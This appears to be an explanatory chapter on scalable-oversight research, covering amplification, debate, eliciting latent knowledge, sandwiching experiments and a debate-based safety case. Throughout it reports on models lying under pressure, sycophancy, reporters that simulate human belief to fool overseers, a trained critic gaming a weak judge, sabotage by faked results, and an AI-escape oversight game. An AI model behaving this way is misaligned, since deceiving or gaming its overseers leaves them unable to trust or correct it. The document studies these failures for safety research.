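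A debate with only a winner and a loser also gives a debater who is behind little reason to avoid a risky lie. If an honest argument would give her a 20% chance of winning and a bluff would give her 30%, she should bluff. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge award a score from −1 to 1 instead, so that a bluff that fails badly scores lower than a narrow defeat.

They also proposed giving each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers a network computes while it works. This would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob could see that Alice represents a claim as false, but he would still have to convince a judge who can't read activations.

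All of these incentives work through training, so a correct verdict between prompted debaters provides little evidence that the game itself produces honesty.

### What early models had learned

Base models learn to predict what people write, including their mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but unhelpful.

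With a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. These figures count "No comment" as truthful. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

The largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues distinguish two causes of false answers. Some occur because the model has not learned a task well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Better prediction should reduce these errors. Others repeat falsehoods that are common in the training text, and better prediction makes the model more likely to repeat them.

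The questions might have been confusing, especially since Lin and colleagues had removed many that GPT-3 answered correctly. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on the trivia questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. GPT-Neo/J showed the same pattern as GPT-3, although nobody had chosen the questions to trick it. This suggests that models trained on similar text share such falsehoods.

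These results are now mainly of historical interest. Askell and colleagues found that a prompt with examples from the test improved scores significantly, and they doubted that the test alone posed a difficult alignment problem. But the same mechanism can still produce false answers on subjects where most of the available text is wrong and nobody has corrected the model.

A model can sometimes recognise that it is likely to be wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that their largest models, with up to 52 billion weights, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability are right. When a model wrote its own answer and then estimated the probability that it was true, the estimate also helped to separate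 right answers from wrong ones. The estimates were better at this when the model first saw several of its other attempts.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also describes training models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. One model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the model had been trained to make these predictions only from questions without accompanying text. In an amplification tree, a node could use such an estimate to decide whether to answer or ask for help.

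The estimate might mostly reflect how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different pretraining data on the questions that only one of them could answer.

| | Questions only model A got right | Questions only model B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average estimate that it knows | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average estimate that it knows | 40.9% | 47.7% |

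Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer, but only by five to seven points, so the models had a little self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests can't separate the truth from what people say is true, and that a model which had learned to deceive could report false confidence.

Training on human approval also teaches models sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading assistants of the time. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In amplification, a sycophantic node may confirm whatever its question implies, and in debate, a sycophantic judge may side with the more insistent debater.

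### Honesty in recent models

Newer models score well on tests of truthfulness, but that doesn't show whether they say what they believe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure this separately by asking a model questions that bring out its belief, then pressuring it to say something else. They count a model as dishonest if it contradicts its own belief, whether or not that belief is correct.

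The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure it uses. In one, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. In others, the model is asked to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, invent statistics, or defend a false statement it made earlier.

On the MASK benchmark, larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, and most leading models readily lied under pressure. This matters for amplification because a more capable node is not automatically more honest. It also complicates debates in which researchers assign the sides, because by MASK's definition a model lies when it defends an answer it believes is false.

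MASK has to infer the model's beliefs from its answers to neutral questions. If the model gave the same false answer to those questions too, it would appear honest but mistaken. The test is therefore good at finding lies that depend on the situation, but would miss a lie the model told consistently.

Ren and colleagues also found that simple methods, such as changing a model's internal representations, can make it more honest. A developer could apply such a method to every node in a tree, though a more honest model can still be wrong.

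A model can also guess when it doesn't know a fact. Suppose a tree contains two subquestions that the model can't answer correctly. If it guesses on 5% of such questions, independently each time, and otherwise says it doesn't know, the chance that at least one false answer enters the tree is about 10% (1 − 0.95²). If it guesses on 60% of them, the chance is 84% (1 − 0.4²). The model may represent these guesses as true, in which case they aren't lies. But whether or not it is lying, the node above receives a definite answer with no sign that it was a guess.

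An omission can do similar damage. If a node forecasts ridership without the survey file and doesn't report that the file was missing, the forecast could reach the planner as if it were complete.

### Trying to find out what a model knows

Some researchers have tried to find ways to extract a model's knowledge without assuming that the model will report it honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. A predictor takes in a camera's view and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

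Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent what will happen to the diamond or the camera, but people watching the video won't know about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

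People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two quite different reporters could learn to answer all of these correctly:

- A direct translator converts what the predictor knows into terms that people understand.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The translator and the simulator give different answers when the system falsifies the camera image in a way that nobody can detect. The translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's is that it is safe. The training data contains no such case, because nobody could label it. Mistakes in the labels make training favour the simulator. If people get 10 of 1,000 training answers wrong, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 and a perfect translator matches only 990.

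Translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's may also be hard in itself. ARC, the research organisation that published the report, describes learning this mapping as the core difficulty. Christiano illustrated it in an interview with Filan by imagining a model that represents the world as atoms, while people think about cats and dogs. The model may represent the position of every atom without having anything that corresponds neatly to "the cat is on the sofa".

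Amplification and debate could help people label harder cases correctly, which would rule out some simulators, but not a simulator of a person who has that help. Such a simulator would match the translator on every question that assisted people answer correctly, and differ only where those people would be fooled. Training a debater on a judge's verdicts creates a similar problem, because it rewards the debater for predicting what the judge will believe.

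In the same interview, Christiano hoped that researchers could look inside a model for a gap between what it knows and what it shows people. One attempt is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It looks for a pattern in the model's activations that behaves as truth should, and needs neither correct answers nor any change to the model's weights:

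1. The researchers write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of these two statements should be true.
2. They record the model's activations for both and remove the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions. Otherwise the method could simply detect which word was there.
3. They train a probe, a very small model that reads the activations, to give a probability to each statement, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

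The probe learns to make this sum as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to zero. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the terms add up to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything does worse, because its first term is zero but its second is 0.25.

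However, other things besides truth fit this description. A probe that swapped true and false throughout would get the same score, so something else has to determine which is which. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also cites evidence that the most prominent pattern left after step 2 may not be the model's knowledge. For example, if every question mentioned the mayor's opinion, "the mayor would agree" would also switch between "Yes" and "No". So would "most people would say this", which would bring back the human simulator. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe has found what the model believes, even though it avoids trusting what the model says.

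### One false belief in a tree and in a debate

Suppose every copy of a model has learned from promotional text that fares usually repay the cost of building a metro. Suppose also that this is false, and that the planner is using the model to choose between the metro and buses.

In a tree built from prompts, one node asks how much of the building cost the fares will cover, and another copy of the model wrongly answers "all of it". The model that writes the subquestions has the same belief, so it has no particular reason to check. Asking five more copies produces the same answer. The planner therefore gets a false total even though every node is honest. If developers then distil the tree's answers, the next model learns to give that total directly.

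The mistake could be discovered by chance. Another branch might return the answer that fares in comparable cities cover only 60% of running costs, which leaves nothing to repay construction. But this helps only if some node receives both answers and detects the conflict. A person in the role of H would be more likely to catch the mistake, because she might doubt the claim and ask for another city's accounts.

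A prompted debate has much the same weakness. Suppose Alice argues that the metro will pay for itself. Bob is a copy of the same model and accepts this claim, so he attacks her estimate of the depot's cost instead. If the judge is a third copy, it will probably accept the claim too.

Training can change this, because Bob is rewarded for winning and not for saying what he believes. Suppose he happens to attack the claim in 1% of debates, or 100 times in 10,000. If the judge can look at another city's accounts, most of these attacks should succeed, and training will make them more common. Debate could therefore expose a false belief that neither player doubted at the start.

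It could also do the opposite if the judge shares the belief and has no way to check it, because Bob's attacks will then fail and training will make them rarer. For judges who cling to their existing beliefs, Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, choosing better judges or teaching people to judge better. A panel of people with different backgrounds might well include someone who knows how cities pay for metros, but copies of a judge that doesn't know this wouldn't know it either.

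Trained debate has a greater advantage over amplification if the copies represent the claim as false but make it anyway. No node in amplification's tree gains anything by revealing this, whereas Bob already knows where Alice's case is weak and can win the debate by pointing it out. Irving and colleagues suggested giving amplification a similar incentive by training the model that writes subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers. In the metro case, that model could learn to ask about fares and running costs together.

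## What experiments with prompted models could and could not test

The case for amplification and debate rests on five claims, and each calls for a different kind of experiment:

| Claim | What a test would need | What prompted models can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a task improves the answer | A task that is hard to do in one go, and the same model answering it directly | All of it |
| A system made of well-meaning parts stays well-meaning | Parts with known intentions, and a chance for the whole to do harm | The system, but not the known intentions |
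| Training on the system's answers keeps it that way | Several rounds of training, and checks for traits that the answers don't show | Nothing, because the weights never change |
| Honest debaters win under strong optimization | Long training against a fallible judge | A weak imitation, by selecting persuasive speeches |
| All this still holds when the model is far abler than the judge | A range of gaps in ability, and an outside way to mark the answers | Small gaps |

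The last claim matters most, since OpenAI hoped that trained debaters would behave well "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge". It also looks impossible to test in advance, because nobody could mark the answers of a model better than everyone.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. The experts only grade the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to make a language model give sound medical advice. The model was trained on more research than any doctor has read, along with plenty of outdated studies and bad advice from social media.

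Bowman and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. In the outer loop, experts check whether it does, and the researchers improve the method and try again. The goal is a method that works the first time the inner loop is run, because nobody can run the outer loop once a model outperforms every expert.

The experiment at Anthropic used the most obvious method, letting a person chat with the model. The model, an assistant with 52 billion weights, often made mistakes. One task came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other was QuALITY, a reading test later used for debates. Its stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. The assistant had the story in its context.

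Each task had its own group of five paid participants. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 chains of thought | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
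| Four people with the assistant, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant beat its own best score by about 10 points on both tasks. These figures cover only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each group; these two had scored 84% and 89% alone, well above the model. Someone who outscores the model can't serve as the weaker supervisor, but excluding such people also removes those the assistant was least likely to help.

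Some of the participants' tactics resembled amplification. On MMLU they asked for definitions and single facts before asking for the answer. They also asked the assistant about each option in a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

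More worryingly, participants' confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80% with the assistant, slightly above their accuracy. The combined vote was most confident, at 99%, on 84 questions, but it was right on only 81% of them. In real use, the inner loop ends when people feel convinced, so this kind of error would go unnoticed.

The experiment is good evidence that one step of amplification works with a real person in the role of H, whereas the 2018 experiments used a short program. It also tests the last claim at a small scale, because the model contained knowledge that its supervisors lacked. It doesn't test the claims about training and optimization, since the model stayed fixed and received no reward for winning.

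### What the experiments left out

Bowman and colleagues' assistant made mistakes without trying to mislead anyone. Asking the same question in several ways exposes a careless error, but a deceptive model might answer consistently. Debate comes closer to the problem of deception because, as Bowman and colleagues point out, even a well-behaved model has to argue misleadingly when it defends a wrong answer. But when Kenton and colleagues told their solver, Alice, to give wrong answers, it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

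Many experiments also created the gap between model and judge by hiding a text from the judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, a judge who hasn't read the story and a debater who has stand in for a non-expert and an expert. But quoting the story can close this gap, whereas a layperson may learn nothing from seeing the decisive line of a proof. The five-minute limit on QuALITY has the same weakness, because participants given another 25 minutes wouldn't need the assistant.

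Two experiments from 2026 did not hide information from the judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debater outscores the model judges on standard benchmarks, and the human judges had no expertise in the topics. This is closer to the intended situation, though the gap between the debater and the strongest model judges was small. The gap was also small in Kenton and colleagues' training runs, where the judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself, eight percentage points fewer than the solver trained by debate. Neither result provides much evidence about a model far more capable than its judge.

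Third, experiments with prompted models leave out optimization. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Research update* that debates between untrained models show only the direction in which training will first push. Letting debaters revise their strategy within the prompt explores further, but this is a different way of learning from training. In one of their training runs on maths problems, a weak judge began to reject many more correct solutions after about 50 steps, even as the solver improved. The critic had learned to write that a solution appeared correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

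Splitting the work into steps can also fail under training. In a test without a critic, Kenton and colleagues asked Alice for short numbered steps so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took some of the model's capacity away from the maths.

Finally, the researchers needed questions with known answers to measure accuracy, but those answers also helped the methods succeed. Bowman and colleagues' participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could tell which tactics worked. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves, which suggests that the feedback mattered little here, but no supervisor of a superhuman model would have it. Researchers can also use known answers to tune their designs. Wells and colleagues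 acknowledge that they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. Relying on known answers also limits which questions researchers can test. Kenton and colleagues expect model judges to have much more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones on questions that have no objective answer, and the choice between a metro and buses is partly such a question.

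### What an early result is worth

The researchers who ran these experiments knew most of this, but they had reasons to go ahead, including the chance to practice. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) presented its critic as a promising sign for using AI to help people supervise AI on difficult tasks. A former team member, writing about the same work on the AI Alignment Forum, called such help "a critical step in the most realistic current plans" for aligning powerful systems. If later plans depend on it, people should find out how it fails while the failures are still harmless. Bowman and colleagues likewise chose plain conversation because they expected to learn from it, though they didn't think it would be good enough for more capable systems.

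The other reason is that a failed experiment can save a lot of work. Arcadia Alignment treats success with selected speeches as necessary, but not sufficient, for success with training. It began with tasks that a program can check, because a form of debate that fails on those will almost certainly fail on vaguer ones. Generating its full set of solutions, critiques and replies took 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question, but let the team compare designs before committing to a training run.

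This is a sensible way to choose between designs, but negative results have not always held up. Arnesen and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate, but their own did. Prompted debate also could not have shown the main benefit that Kenton and colleagues found, which was that accuracy stayed stable during training. A failed experiment with prompted models is therefore evidence against that format with those models, but much weaker evidence against trained debate.

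### Wider gaps and hostile opponents

Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) later used debate training on models that had been made to underperform or mislead on certain subjects. They found that the models recovered more slowly when judges were weaker or debates were longer.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the gap in ability between overseer and opponent in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and gave each model separate Elo ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in four games. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once play is as good as it can be.

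The games were debate, the party game Mafia, a search for a flaw that another model had hidden in a program, and a simulated AI's attempt to escape from a company. In debates on TruthfulQA questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judge. This is encouraging, but it partly follows from the setup, because the debaters argue for opposite sides. In the hidden-flaw game, the opponents improved faster than the overseers, mainly because more capable models more often produced a flaw that worked, though their working flaws were no harder to spot.

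Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which each model oversees a slightly abler one, which in turn oversees the next. If skill rises at the same rate as general ability on both sides, the chance that all n steps succeed is

p(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

Here Δ is the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final model, and A is the overseer's advantage over an equally able opponent. With Δ = 800 and A = 400, the chance that every step succeeds is 9% with one step, 25% with two, 33% with four and 27% with eight. Adding steps makes each one smaller and easier, but it also adds chances to fail.

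They use the slopes from their experiments to estimate success rates at a gap of 400 points: 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws and 9.4% for the escape game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mentions debate's lead. But debate's rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

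The opponents in these games deceived only because a prompt told them to. The chain also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer wins. An overseer that finds a hidden flaw has caught one bad act, but the games don't test the third claim in the table, that training would then produce a trustworthy model.

### A safety case for debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, started from the other end and asked what evidence would be enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their imagined system is a pretrained model, fine-tuned through prover-estimator debate, that does AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and returns a paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger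 they examine is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Their argument has four parts:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to the best play possible.
2. When they play that well, the system's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because the debates and the training continue.
4. The system can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

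They define honesty here as giving correct answers, so the argument never has to establish what the model believes.

The first part needs a proof that good players exist within realistic limits on computation, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the model hasn't avoided certain winning moves. Training reinforces only what a model tries, so a debater could protect a weakness by never using the counterargument that exposes it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. A proof that good players exist also doesn't show that training will produce them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that research on oversight should put learning at its centre.

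There is now some evidence on whether training levels off. Kenton and colleagues matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Neither player seemed to improve after about 40% of the training, and the matches showed no clear sign of the cycles that had worried Irving and colleagues in 2018. Both players could still be missing better strategies.

For the second part, developers would have to show that one line of debate gives the same result as judging every possible argument and counterargument, and that this exhaustive process would reach the truth. It could fail if a debater used "cost" to mean construction in one branch and construction plus running costs in another, because a judge who sees only the end of one branch would miss the switch. Judges' random errors should average out over training, but shared biases won't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through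 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found a possible example in panels of similar judges, where minority members who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than those who started with a wrong answer were persuaded to correct it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

The third and fourth parts depend on how small the error rate is. Suppose the system takes 2,000 actions in one run, and faking a result unnoticed would take 30 bad ones. With an error rate of 0.1%, the developers should expect two bad actions, far too few to fake a result. At 2% they should expect 40, which is enough. After Kenton and colleagues' debate training, about a quarter of the final answers were still wrong. Those were hard competition problems, and most actions in a research project are easier, but nobody has measured the kind of error rate this argument needs. Where a single error could be disastrous,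 both parts fail completely.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this line of research more broadly for rarely treating a safety case as a tool for managing hazards throughout a system's life, as engineers in safety-critical industries do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such oversight protocols in production.
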